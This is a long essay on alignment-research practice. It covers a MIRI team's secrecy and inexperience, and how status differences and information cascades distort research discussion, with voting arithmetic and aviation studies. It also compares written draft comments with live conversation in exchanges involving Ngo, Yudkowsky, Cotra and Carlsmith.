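Soares kept most of his detailed ideas about how minds work from the team because he thought they were close to insights that could help people build more powerful AI. He saw some benefit in sharing them, but he thought good researchers could manage without them and that this team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk. The team therefore had to solve part of the problem from scratch while trying to learn a way of thinking whose main results they couldn't see.

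The team also faced limits on what it could tell other people. According to Kwa, members needed Soares's approval to pass on his ideas but could share their own freely. This rule was hard to apply because the project was meant to help them absorb Soares's way of thinking. Before sharing anything, they would have had to discuss at length which of his ideas it came from, so they mostly didn't share. Soares later said that his agreement was with Hebbar and left such decisions to Hebbar's judgement, and that this had perhaps never been made clear to the rest of the team.

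The worry was that the team's way of thinking would spread to other alignment researchers, then to OpenAI, and speed up its work. One member later estimated the chance of this at very roughly 2.5% to 7.5%, multiplying a 15% chance that the ideas were useful by a 15% to 50% chance that they would spread. Kwa thinks the team was too cautious and could have worked openly until it started to produce impressive results. Gillen considered the rules basically reasonable.

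Kwa mentions Buck Shlegeris's criticism in the same part of his account. The team talked with Shlegeris only around the end of the project, and Kwa wished they had done so sooner. Secrecy probably caused the delay, but it needn't have. Many of the problems Shlegeris raised were with the project's theory of change, its account of how the research would eventually make AI safer. The team could probably have outlined that to an outsider in the first month without revealing anything Soares wanted to protect.

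Soares was badly placed to provide this criticism, because Shlegeris questioned whether Soares's own approach offered any easy discoveries. Hebbar and Gillen continued with conceptual work after the project, so Shlegeris's objections might not have ended the project. But if the members had heard them early, each could have decided whether to stay while most of a year remained.

### Inexperience or an impossible problem

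Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience. Kwa wished someone on the team had more, and became convinced that general research experience is real and matters a lot. He also thought the field was unusually unforgiving, because a researcher has to find an approach that is both tractable and relevant, and the work is useless if it lacks either.

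These explanations are hard to separate, because no experienced team attempted the same thing under the same conditions. Kwa compares the team with researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, who had worked on inferring what people want from how they behave. They too began with a conflict, since theorems suggested this was impossible, yet people do it all the time. They got past the confusion fairly quickly and moved on to ordinary theory and experiments. When LessWrong's Raemon asked whether they were better at it or had an easier problem, Kwa guessed that the problem was simpler, but said he didn't know the details.

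Better mentoring would probably have helped the team learn more than it would have helped them make discoveries. If Gillen's factor of two is right, perfect communication would have let the team make two years' progress in one, but MIRI had worked on related problems for far longer without solving them. Despite his complaints, Kwa says the team would definitely not have expected to do better without Soares, because the project was a bet on his unusual approach.

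### Afterwards

Kwa looked for work with faster feedback, in interpretability and in methods for limiting what an untrustworthy AI can do. MIRI appointed a new research manager, Lisa Thiergart, who took over managing new research staff. Thiergart announced that anyone who wanted Soares as a manager in future would first read accounts like these and talk to people who had worked with him, then start with a trial period.

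Another member of the team describes the following year in *Retrospective 12 sic months since MIRI*. They left agreeing with MIRI that its research was "hard and terrible", but unsure whether everyone else's was worse, as MIRI believed. They gave themselves until the end of September to find out by reading, thinking and talking to people. When the deadline came, they felt they only needed to think a little longer, and carried on for two more months. Eventually they were so embarrassed by their lack of progress that they stopped wanting to talk to anyone.

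The team recovered in January, on a machine-learning engineering course in London, where they explained their half-formed ideas to people who were new to them. Within weeks they had a crux for whether to do MIRI's kind of research, and a way to test it by experiment. A researcher at Apollo spent a weekend helping them build a first version. They still think people should understand a view well before rejecting it, but now believe the effort needs a limit. Without one, a person can only end up accepting the view or investigating it forever. This is a useful warning for anyone following Ngo's suggestion to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview until they can rederive its conclusions.

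They then became a mentor themselves, with a team of four. Progress often stalled while the mentees waited for the new mentor to make decisions, partly because the mentor avoided questions that might mean throwing away a large piece of work. On their next project, the mentor gave each mentee a separate line of research from the start and had a clearer plan, and thought it went significantly better.

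## How differences in status distort research conversations

Alex Turner spent the last four years of a six-year doctorate on AI alignment, and when he finished in 2022 he published a list of his mistakes. He had read other people's work through what he called a "status lens". When a respected researcher wrote something confusing, Turner assumed he was misreading it and glossed over it. He would have agreed that too much modesty is unproductive, but it didn't occur to him that a respected person's claim might be wrong. He also dreaded harsh comments on his posts, so he tried to write things that nobody could criticise.

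That spring, Quintin Pope brought Turner a new theory of alignment. Turner soon gave it about a 5% chance of leading fairly directly to a solution. He decided that this was worth a 95% chance of looking a little silly, and began looking for more people to read it. He thinks he would once have waited until he understood every part of the theory, believing that was prudent.

Turner also gives an example of his new habit. He read that dogs are born salivating at the sight of food, and doubted it. After about eight minutes of searching, he found one of Pavlov's lectures, which describes puppies that had drunk only milk and didn't salivate at bread or meat. But a commenter pointed out that the claim may still be true, since dogs could be born to salivate at whatever they later learn to recognise as food.

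Another commenter thought Turner was being hard on himself. A new doctoral student who finds a paper confusing has usually misunderstood it, while a few years later the author is more likely to be at fault. So students should defer a lot at first and gradually less, which is roughly what Turner did. The commenter also thought it sensible to build up credibility and then risk some of it on Pope's theory, and worried that newcomers would read the list as advice to do the opposite from the start.

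This seems right about beginners, but it relies on students noticing when they are no longer beginners, which Turner did only in his final spring. A student who skips the confusing parts also gets little practice at working out whose mistake caused the confusion.

### Why a student might agree

Suppose a mentor says a proposal won't work, and the student nods and drops the subject. The mentor can't tell from the nod whether the student was persuaded or is deferring to the mentor's status.

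| What has happened | What the student thinks | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable deference | The mentor is probably right, given their record on similar questions | The student can say which part they took on trust |
| Self-censorship | The mentor is wrong or has missed something | The student tells a friend something different afterwards |
| Imitation to win approval | Whatever the mentor seems to like, perhaps sincerely | The student's opinion changes when they change mentor |
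| Silence that the mentor misreads as agreement | Nothing definite, because they are confused or still thinking | The student can't explain the mentor's objection |

These distortions often occur together. When someone withholds a disagreement, as Kwa did with Soares, the mentor may take the silence for agreement and become overconfident. If five students nod, the mentor can feel as though five people have checked the argument.

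Junior researchers can imitate senior ones in unhelpful ways even when the senior ones don't want them to. Turner wanted to know as much as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Shlegeris, who could draw on physics and many other subjects. He felt obliged to catch up, and studied a lot of mathematics partly for that reason. One of the three, apparently Shlegeris, replied that he felt bad about his part in this. He had studied science largely because he found it exciting, and guessed that the same time spent on applied mathematics or computer science would have helped his alignment research more.

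Status also changes the objections that people do raise. Pope wrote that when a respected researcher seems to have made a simple mistake, others either assume there is no mistake or come up with a more complicated one, because that seems less insulting. The researcher may then answer the complicated objection well without hearing the simple one.

### What a group loses by following its best member

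Suppose a senior researcher and five juniors have to decide whether an argument is sound. On questions like this, the senior is right 80% of the time and each junior 65% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the juniors all follow the senior, the group is right 80% of the time.

Now suppose everybody writes down an independent impression first. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) analyses a rule for combining such votes, which Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 to be the best one when errors are independent and everyone's accuracy is known. Each vote gets a weight equal to the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right:

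weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The senior's weight is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, and each junior's is ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62, so the senior counts for about 2.2 juniors. A three-to-two majority against the senior has a margin of only one, which isn't enough. The group should overrule the senior when at least four of the five juniors disagree, because their margin is then at least three.

At least four juniors are right 42.8% of the time, and at least four are wrong 5.4% of the time. The group's accuracy is

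0.8 × (1 − 0.054) + 0.2 × 0.428 = 0.84

In a hundred decisions, the juniors would overrule the senior about 13 times and be right in nearly nine of those. A simple majority vote of the six, with the senior breaking ties, produces exactly the same decisions without anyone having to calculate logarithms.

The improvement from 80% to 84% is modest, but a research group may lose more than that when a junior stays silent. The calculation counts only votes, and a junior who has found a counterexample can settle the question alone.

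On the other hand, the juniors' errors probably aren't independent. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much this matters. If the votes of any two members have correlation γ, then n of them are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters, judged by how much the share of votes varies. At a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand people are worth no more than about ten.

To see how this affects accuracy, suppose the five juniors sometimes all take their opinion from the same essay, which is right 65% of the time, and otherwise think independently. The correlation between their votes then equals the fraction of the time they all follow the essay. The group doesn't know when they are doing so and keeps using the same voting rule.

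| How often the juniors share one opinion | Independent juniors they are worth | How often the group is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 84.2% |
| 10% of the time | 3.6 | 82.3% |
| 20% | 2.8 | 80.4% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 78.5% |

The benefit disappears when the juniors share an opinion about 22% of the time, and beyond that the group would do better to follow the senior. Once the figure passes about 11%, the group should stop overruling the senior when all five juniors disagree, but should still do so when only four disagree, because the fifth junior's vote shows that the others weren't all repeating the essay.

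People who enter alignment research tend to read the same essays and attend the same few programmes, so a correlation of 0.2 wouldn't be surprising. The problem is worse if the juniors learned their opinions from the senior, because they will then repeat the senior's mistakes and their votes will look like confirmation.

### Cascades

A group can lose its members' information even when nobody is afraid or trying to impress anyone. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who choose one after another between two options. Each person has a private clue that points to the better option with probability p, and can see earlier people's choices but not their clues.

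The first person follows their own clue. The second makes the same choice if their clue agrees, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If the first two make the same choice, the third should copy them whatever their own clue suggests. The third person's choice then reveals nothing new, so the fourth is in the same position, and so is everyone after that. This is an informational cascade. In a long queue, the probability that people settle on the better option is

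p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

If each person's clue is right 65% of the time, like the juniors' opinions, the queue settles on the right answer 69% of the time. Adding people to the end doesn't improve this. If about a hundred people voted independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

A cascade starts immediately if the best-informed person speaks first. Suppose the senior says that the argument is sound, and a junior had privately thought it wasn't. The senior's opinion gives odds of 4 to 1 that it is sound, and the junior's own gives odds of 1.86 to 1 that it isn't. Dividing 4 by 1.86 leaves odds of 2.15 to 1, or a 68% chance, that the senior is right, so the junior should agree. The other juniors reason the same way, and the group's chance of being right is back to 80%, the same as the senior's alone.

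The juniors have acted rationally, and assuring them that it is safe to disagree wouldn't change what they say. Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish this behavior from a model by Scharfstein and Stein in which managers copy each other to look capable. Reassurance could help with that kind of copying.

Juniors could still pass on what they know by giving credences instead of verdicts. A junior who had first disagreed with the senior would now be 68% confident in the senior's view, while one who had agreed all along would be 88% confident. Both would say "I agree", but their credences would show what each had thought independently.

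Some people in the field suspect they are in something like a cascade. One person who had helped run MATS wrote that they had copied their opinions about which alignment approaches were good entirely from one circle in Berkeley. They also wondered whether people at every level, up to the major funders, assumed somebody above them had worked out the big questions.

### Silence in offices and cockpits

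Research on speaking up to superiors comes mostly from workplaces where mistakes are easier to recognise than in conceptual alignment research. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four remembered at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss, and only about half were generally comfortable speaking up. The most common reason for silence was fear that others would see them in a bad light, which would damage relationships they valued.

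The interviewees most often kept quiet about the competence of a boss or colleague (37.5%) and about problems with how the organisation worked (35%). Of those who could speak about only some things, most could discuss particular tasks or projects but not wider concerns. One man at a non-profit said that staff generally didn't tell the project directors about "holes in the research process".

The 85% figure is less dramatic than it sounds because it includes anyone who had ever kept quiet, and the volunteers knew what the study was about. The difference between topics is more useful. A student may happily correct a step in a mentor's proof but never mention that the whole approach seems hopeless, even though the mentor would learn more from hearing that.

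Airlines have worked on this problem for decades. Bienefeld and Grote asked 1,751 crew members at one airline about occasions when they could have spoken up, for *Silence That May Kill* (2012). The crew members had stayed silent on half of those occasions. First officers (the junior pilots) and pursers were silent most often, and captains least often. According to HuffPost, the airline had a good safety record and trained its crews well above the usual standard.

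In surveys like this, people have to remember and interpret their own silence. In *Hierarchy in the cockpit*, Fabre and colleagues instead ran an experiment to see how a captain affects a junior pilot's decisions. According to Psych Safety's summary of the study, also titled *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, seventeen nearly qualified student pilots judged 50 landing situations, first alone and then with an Airbus A380 captain. For each one, they chose whether to land or "go around", which means abandoning the approach and trying again.

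The captain was working with the experimenters. He arrived in uniform, shook the student's hand and told an invented story about landing successfully in bad conditions. He then chose to land in every situation except the extremely risky ones. In this part, each student made a private decision before learning the captain's choice and a final one afterwards.

One of the researchers reported in The Conversation that in moderately risky situations, students became 19% more likely to land than when alone, even before they knew the captain's choice. The researchers think the students wanted to impress him. In highly risky situations the increase was 15%, but it appeared only after students learned his decision, and those who saw him as more authoritative adapted more. The researchers attribute this to fear of opposing him.

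The experiment can't establish those motives. Part of the change may have been reasonable deference, since a professional who says he landed safely in bad weather has given the students some evidence that such landings are possible. The sample was tiny, but the experiment does show that answers given in private aren't necessarily independent.

Even when junior people speak up, others may not listen. In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) studied cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Crew members voiced concerns in 170 of them, but crews listened less to junior members than to captains. In one accident, a flight engineer warned twice that the plane was losing airspeed, but the others ignored the warnings because they were looking for a light on the ground. The plane stalled and crashed.

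People also raised concerns less often on flights where colleagues ignored or dismissed them, though this explained only about 4% of the variation. Listening has improved since airlines began training crews in communication in the early 1980s, but apparently only at airlines from countries where people are less accepting of hierarchy. Noort and colleagues studied only accidents, so they can't say how many disasters crews avoided because someone spoke up and others listened.

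The same person can be timid with one colleague and domineering with another. A paramedic interviewed for *The views, opinions and decision-making of UK-based paramedics* would probably go along with a senior colleague and tell a junior one to follow the paramedic's plan. The paramedic would give reasons and ask whether the other person agreed, but only if that person was an equal. If researchers behave like this, mentors and students will exchange the fewest reasons in the conversations where students most need them.

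These findings carry over to alignment research only in part. A first officer who thinks the plane is too low can check an instrument, and could die if the captain is wrong. A student who doubts a definition of agency has no instrument to check and faces no immediate danger, so can more easily put off speaking up. This suggests silence could be more common in research. But researchers also have weeks to return to a subject, can write instead of speaking, and belong to a field that admires people who find mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured which of these differences matter more. It seems safe to apply the mechanisms these studies describe to alignment research, but not the percentages they report.

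### The case for deferring

The best argument for deference is that beginners may be right much less than 65% of the time. The group should follow the senior even when all five juniors in the example disagree if each junior is right less than about 57% of the time, or if the juniors stay at 65% but the senior is right more than about 96% of the time. A beginner who insists on forming their own opinion about everything may then spend months reaching worse answers than the mentor could have given right away.

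When the captain advised against landing in extremely risky situations, the student pilots took far fewer risks than they had alone. In 8% of those situations, students still wrongly trusted their own judgment and insisted on landing.

Deference also lets a student learn an approach properly. Someone who disputes every premise in the first month may never see what the approach can do. Nobody has time to investigate every question that affects their work, so a theorist has to trust other people about computing costs and government policy, for instance, and probably about most of alignment too.

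But to use this argument, we have to know that the mentor is right 80% of the time. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* also considers the case where people's accuracy has to be estimated from their past answers. Conceptual researchers seldom have past answers that have been marked right or wrong, so they may estimate a mentor's accuracy from reputation, which partly depends on how many people already defer to the mentor.

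The case for deferring to mentors is strongest on questions where they have a track record, such as whether somebody has tried an idea before, whether a proof has a familiar gap or how long a project will take. It is weaker on whether a whole research programme will help. Turner's habit of sorting what people tell him into observations and inferences is useful here. If a mentor says "I have seen five proposals like this fail", that is an observation the student has little reason to doubt, but "so yours will fail" is an inference the student can examine.

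Students can also spend three months on a mentor's preferred project without sharing the mentor's confidence in it. If they record their own credences and the mentor's, and turn out to be right several times, they have a reason to defer less.

### What might help

The easiest remedy is to follow CFAR's advice for double-crux and have everyone write down their views before talking. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a group may do better if early choices stay hidden until several people have chosen. They add that it may be best for the least accurate people to decide first. They couldn't easily see how that order would arise by itself, but a mentor can ask for it.

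This prevents cascades but doesn't fully prevent imitation. The pilots' private decisions shifted after one handshake and a story, and a student who has worked with a mentor for six months knows far more about what the mentor likes. The most independent record is probably the one a student makes before the first meeting.

A moderator can collect the written views, call on quieter people and ask the senior researcher to restate an objection until the person who raised it is satisfied. This should help most when the senior researcher would otherwise take silence for agreement. The moderator has to be willing to interrupt the senior researcher, and a student who moderates a meeting with their own supervisor has the same reasons to keep quiet as everyone else.

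In aviation, if either pilot calls for a go-around, the crew must abandon the landing, even if the captain disagrees. A research team could let any member require an outside review of the project without first winning the argument. The review should take little enough effort that people can ask for one without feeling they have accused somebody. But a rule alone won't be enough. The Conversation cites one study in which pilots continued 95% of the approaches they should have abandoned, and others in which first officers called for go-arounds less often than captains.

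A second mentor helps juniors see which questions need more thought. Suppose two seniors are each right 80% of the time, independently. They agree 68% of the time, and when they do, they are right 94% of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. If the juniors followed one of the two on those questions, they would still be right only 80% of the time overall. If the five juniors voted on them instead, the group would be right about 88% of the time overall.

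This works only if the second mentor makes different mistakes from the first, so someone from the same office who trained under the same people is a poor choice. It also helps if the second mentor has no say over the student's funding or references. One well-informed outsider can help a lot, because an information cascade is based on what the first few people knew, however many have joined since.

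Anonymity protects people from retaliation and embarrassment, and suits questions with short answers. A team could vote anonymously each month on whether its project is still worth doing. Anonymity is less useful for arguments, because the mentor can't easily ask an anonymous critic what they meant. In a team of four, the mentor will probably recognise the writer anyway. Anonymity also hides who has relevant experience, so the group can't give those people's views more weight.

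Seniors can do the most to reduce these distortions by saying how confident they are and why. If the senior in the example admits to being only 60% sure on this question, the odds in favour of the senior's view are 1.5 to 1. A junior who favours the opposite view at 1.86 to 1 should now keep that view, with a credence of 55%. Seniors can therefore prevent a cascade by admitting that they are unsure. Giving reasons helps in a way that giving a number can't, because a junior may know that one of the reasons is false.

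How a senior researcher responds to disagreement also matters. In a laboratory experiment and two surveys by Morrison, See and Pan, people who felt powerless were more likely to keep quiet. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* reports that this effect was much smaller among people who saw their supervisor as open to input. Most mentors say they welcome criticism, so a student probably learns little from hearing it. The student will learn more from how the mentor responds to the first objection, especially if the mentor changes a plan because of it.

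## Comments on drafts compared with live conversation

Researchers who want criticism of an argument can talk it through with someone or send out a draft. In alignment research, readers often leave inline comments on a shared online document, and the author can reply to each one. Three documents from 2021 later appeared in public along with the criticism they received: Ngo's statement of his own views, a research proposal by Ajeya Cotra, and a long report by Joe Carlsmith. Outsiders can read each objection and the reply to it, and see whether anyone revised the text or changed their mind.

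Most of these commenters were established researchers, and they agreed to publication. The documents are therefore weak evidence of what a student would dare to write on a mentor's draft.

### Ngo writes down his own view

During the September conversations, Ngo mostly asked about Yudkowsky's views. On 25 September, eleven days after the third session, Ngo posted a document about his own views. He argued that chimpanzees have fairly general intelligence but can't do science because evolution didn't select for applying that intelligence to science. Similarly, an AI trained only to answer questions might answer them as well as people do but still struggle to influence the world.

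Ngo first called such a system an "oracle AGI", and Yudkowsky asked in a comment what that meant. He thought that if it meant an AI that writes plans without carrying them out, anyone could turn it into an agent by connecting its outputs to a motor. Four days later, Ngo replied that he had removed the word and clarified the passage. Yudkowsky answered 17 minutes later that his objection applied just as much to AIs that answer questions, and asked which restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world without making the AI dangerous.

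The edit made the document clearer but didn't address the objection, and the published copy contains no answer to Yudkowsky's question. The other two threads in which Ngo replied to Yudkowsky also end with an unanswered question, in both cases from Ngo. In one of them, Yudkowsky had remarked that no AI would pass an unrestricted Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, until after the world ended. Ngo asked how competent a judge an AI could fool before then, and how many hours that judge could have to prepare. This was a good way to turn the remark into a forecast, and having four days to think may have helped Ngo come up with it. But a question is much easier to ignore in a document than in conversation, where ignoring it is awkward. When Ngo had asked a similar question live on 14 September, about the most impressive technology Yudkowsky expected to see, Yudkowsky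 answered.

A simple misunderstanding that would take seconds to clear up in speech can also take over an hour in comments. Beth Barnes, another researcher, commented on an earlier draft that predicting the world and influencing it seemed much more alike than living as a chimp and doing science. Ngo replied 44 minutes later that Yudkowsky's position was too strong for this point to support it. After another 34 minutes, Barnes explained that this wasn't a defence of Yudkowsky, "just disagreeing with you".

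The clearest change of mind in the comments was about politics. Ngo had guessed that the US and China could stop any other country from leading in AI with about as much effort as it took to ban chemical and biological weapons. Yudkowsky called this wholly false. He said nobody made much money from chemical weapons, whereas stopping other countries from leading in AI would mean closing profitable chip factories in allied countries, probably under threat of military action. He expected someone with more political experience to confirm this, and Carl Shulman did within two and a half hours. But Shulman added that all the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain, which would make them much easier to control if dangerous AI needs a lot of computing power.

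On 4 October, Yudkowsky wrote that Shulman's point had moved him somewhat. That evening, they used the comment thread like a live chat, discussing for less than two hours how quickly the world could replace ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print those chips. They agreed that two years would be too short and ten would be enough.

Shulman could contribute because the exchange was in writing, and he could read it and answer the part he knew about when it suited him. Readers can also use the record to check what changed. Yudkowsky described himself as moving from effort on the scale of World War II to effort on the scale of World War I. But he had already written "closer to WW1" in his September comment, so he may have moved less than he thought.

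Ngo changed his mind too, apparently while writing. To judge what governments might do about AI, he listed past efforts in rough order of difficulty, from banning chemical weapons to fighting the Second World War, and compared his hopes with them. He concluded that his initial optimism about governments wasn't justified. He had found the arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he expected, but overall he now thought AI was riskier than he had before. This is close to the "before and after" that Soares had wanted from him and that eleven hours of live discussion hadn't produced.

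### What Cotra changed and what she left alone

In early March 2021, Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at MIRI, commented on a draft by Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted researchers to practise on models that were already better than some people at a fuzzy task such as giving health advice. GPT-3 contained a lot of medical knowledge, but it was trained to predict text, and nobody knew how to make it give the best advice it could. Solving that problem would be practice for supervising systems with more knowledge than any person.

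Small, specific objections got quick results. The draft said that the game of Go poses no real alignment problem, because a program can always determine who won. Yudkowsky replied that a reliable score solves only some of the problems. Cotra then narrowed the claim to "outer" alignment, which is about whether the score rewards the right thing. She added that "inner" problems, which are about what the system ends up pursuing, might appear at some scale.

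Another comment corrected the draft's claim that most MIRI researchers probably considered this kind of work very unpromising or even harmful. Yudkowsky thought the claim was unfair. He said that every year or two he asked Chris Olah whether Olah's interpretability research had all the resources it could use. Cotra hadn't known this. She wrote a new summary that described Yudkowsky's position as "cautious relative optimism", and he endorsed it. Comments are very good for correcting descriptions of someone's views, because that person can approve the exact words before anyone else reads them.

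Hubinger objected to the whole idea. He feared that researchers who set out to make a model useful would spend most of their time on engineering for one task, and he wanted them to work directly on getting models to answer honestly instead. Cotra replied that this might lead people to fix errors anyone could notice, when the interesting challenge was to get a model to do better than its supervisors. Hubinger hadn't considered that and became more favourable, but the two kept disagreeing about usefulness. In the tenth message of the thread, Cotra illustrated the level of usefulness she meant with a paper in which researchers used human feedback to train a model to summarise text. Hubinger said this was a good example of what he wanted too, so maybe they just agreed.

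If the example had come in the second message, they could have skipped much of the thread. In conversation, a puzzled listener can ask "like what?" straight away. Yudkowsky had also praised the paper, but in a comment on a different passage, so the discussion of one idea was split between two places in the margin.

Hubinger still worried that people would end up doing a lot of useless product engineering. Cotra added a section on why researchers shouldn't concentrate on testing long-term solutions instead, and said after publication that she still didn't find the objection convincing. The new section probably helped readers more than a quiet change of emphasis would have, because they could see the objection and judge her answer.

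The largest disagreements had the least effect on the draft. Cotra wrote that a clean, one-shot solution to alignment might or might not be possible. Yudkowsky commented that it wasn't, at least not for humanity in time, and no reply appears. When he disputed how neural networks generalise, Cotra said that MIRI had been arguing with people about this for ages and that it probably didn't make sense to do so in the comments. That was a reasonable way to get a post finished. Unlike employees in the studies of silence, who often kept their wider concerns to themselves, Yudkowsky stated his plainly, but the draft was too close to finished to accommodate them. An author who wants to hear that the premise is wrong should ask before writing a draft.

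### Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%

Carlsmith's report, which he made public in April 2021, put the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises, each of which assumed the ones before it:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.05

The first three premises were that people could build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power, that they would have strong incentives to do so, and that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive. The last three were that some of the dangerous versions would do over $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, that this would end with nearly everyone permanently disempowered, and that this disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

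Open Philanthropy's questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked reviewers for rough probabilities, on the grounds that they are better than words like "plausible", and offered an e-mail exchange or a call with Carlsmith while they were reading. Another copy of the form invited the reviewer to comment on a personal copy of the draft. The answers would go to Carlsmith by default, but the reviewer could send anything private to a colleague of his. These precautions are sensible because reviewers with separate copies can't anchor on one another's verdicts, and a reviewer who doesn't want to criticise the author directly can send the criticism to the colleague.

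The reviewers' published estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, the higher figure coming from Soares. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), published with Carlsmith's replies inserted, used a shorter version of the argument.

| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
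| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| The dangerous ones disempower humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

The premises' probabilities are multiplied together, so the ratios in the last column multiply too. Timing contributes a factor of only 1.3 to a 17-fold gap, but Soares wrote out six numbered arguments about it. Carlsmith answered several before saying that debating timelines probably wasn't the best use of their time here, whereas on a call he could have said so after the first.

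Soares particularly struggled to see why Carlsmith thought alignment might be manageable. He made four guesses, gave reasons against the first three, and then said his main guess was that Carlsmith was approaching the question in a way that seemed foreign to Soares. He said it would be much easier to find someone who disagreed, perhaps Carlsmith, and have "a bit of a back-and-forth". Carlsmith's explanation was fairly simple. He gave some weight to many hopeful possibilities, such as slower progress or easier alignment, and together they added up. Yudkowsky had the same difficulty with Ngo when he answered a person who wasn't there, and a reviewer working alone has even less to go on.

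Soares and Carlsmith did find something like a crux in writing. Soares argued that the world wouldn't learn from an AI disaster, since covid had cost about $10 trillion and he didn't expect it to lead even to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but he described a scenario in which an AI crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before governments stop it by turning off the internet. He said he would expect bans and even threats of war afterwards. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but he didn't expect it to happen, because an AI would need to fall within a narrow range of ability to do that much damage without killing everyone. They therefore disagreed more about whether such an event could occur than about how governments would react to it. Carlsmith could be this specific partly because he had time to construct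 the scenario.

### Does multiplying make the risk look small?

Soares also objected to Carlsmith's method, arguing that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each premise a probability not too far from 50%. With n premises, the final estimate then tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, which is 12.5% for three premises and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares tried the six-premise version himself and got 69%, so splitting up his beliefs more finely had lowered his estimate by eight percentage points.

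He suggested two corrections. The first is to be more confident in later premises, because whatever made the early ones true probably makes the later ones more likely too. The second is to write out the opposite conclusion as a chain. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers handle it competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival, so the same cautious habits now imply that catastrophe is likely.

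Carlsmith replied that some claims really do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then get hit by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to multiply. He thought the skill lay in dividing an argument where the real uncertainties are, and that three premises was about the minimum here. He also pointed out that humanity might survive without meeting all of Soares's conditions. This makes a large difference. If it would certainly survive with all three and had a 30% chance otherwise, its overall chance would be

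0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3 = 0.46

which is about twice as high.

Carlsmith is right that counting the premises can't show that an estimate is too low. But Soares's second correction is a good test, because someone whose answer depends heavily on which conclusion they break into premises doesn't have a stable estimate yet. Carlsmith found that framing helpful. Eli Lifland raised a similar concern in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2022). He thought that asking how to avoid catastrophe, rather than how to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, might bias Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers towards low numbers. A standard form makes reviews easy to compare, but it also leads everyone to think in the author's terms.

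By May 2022, Carlsmith's estimate had risen to more than 10%, but it is unclear whether Soares influenced the change. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith explained that he had given a 65% chance that machines able to outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion would exist by 2070. An overall risk of 5% therefore implied that, once they existed, humanity would have about a 92% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. When he imagined actually facing such machines, he expected to be more frightened than those odds implied. He says he realised this fairly quickly after releasing the report, and his explanation doesn't credit a reviewer. Soares may still have helped, since Carlsmith had told him he was considering raising the probability that trillion-dollar damage would escalate to total disempowerment.

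One LessWrong commenter felt the exchange gave them better access to MIRI's strategic thinking than before, though they found it more clarifying than persuasive. The last round is incomplete because Soares didn't want to tidy up his quick replies. Rob Bensinger of MIRI summarised some of them instead.

### Many threads or one conversation

Yudkowsky spent about 45 minutes on Ngo's document on 25 September, commenting on Turing tests, simulated environments, chimpanzees and treaties. Each comment began its own thread, so Ngo could answer one without dropping another. In a live session, time spent on one topic leaves less for the others, and Ngo and Yudkowsky dropped a promising question about AlphaFold for this reason. If the question had been a written comment, they could have returned to it later.

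A page of comments doesn't show which one matters most. An author can resolve twenty remarks about wording and feel that the review went well, while the objection that should have stopped the project is still unanswered at the bottom of the page. In conversation, people can see what bothers the other person and keep discussing it, as Christiano and Alfour did when they discovered they were picturing different designs.

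Typed live chat, which MIRI and Conjecture both used, falls between draft comments and live conversation. Replies come within minutes and everyone has a record, but people type more slowly than they talk, can't hear each other's tone, and still have to follow one topic at a time.

### How comments come across

The experimental evidence is clearest on tone. Kruger, Epley and colleagues ran five experiments for *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) and found that people tend to overestimate how well they communicate by e-mail. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, reported that people correctly judged whether a message was sarcastic or sincere about 75% of the time when they heard it, and 50% when they read it. The readers did no better than chance, and they didn't realise how often they were wrong.

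This happens because writers hear their own tone as they type and forget that the reader can't. In one of the experiments, according to The Psychologist, people who watched a joke performed before they e-mailed it were more likely to overestimate how funny the recipient would find it.

Similarly, Cotra couldn't tell whether one of Yudkowsky's margin comments on her draft was agreement with some elaboration or an objection to the framing. He answered that it was something like "I might have phrased that differently". At another point, she said his comments were far more positive than expected. Cotra could ask what he meant, but a student who gets a blunt comment from a mentor may assume the worst. Mentors could prevent much of this by starting each comment with what they want done, such as "change this", "I disagree, but leave it" or "only a thought".

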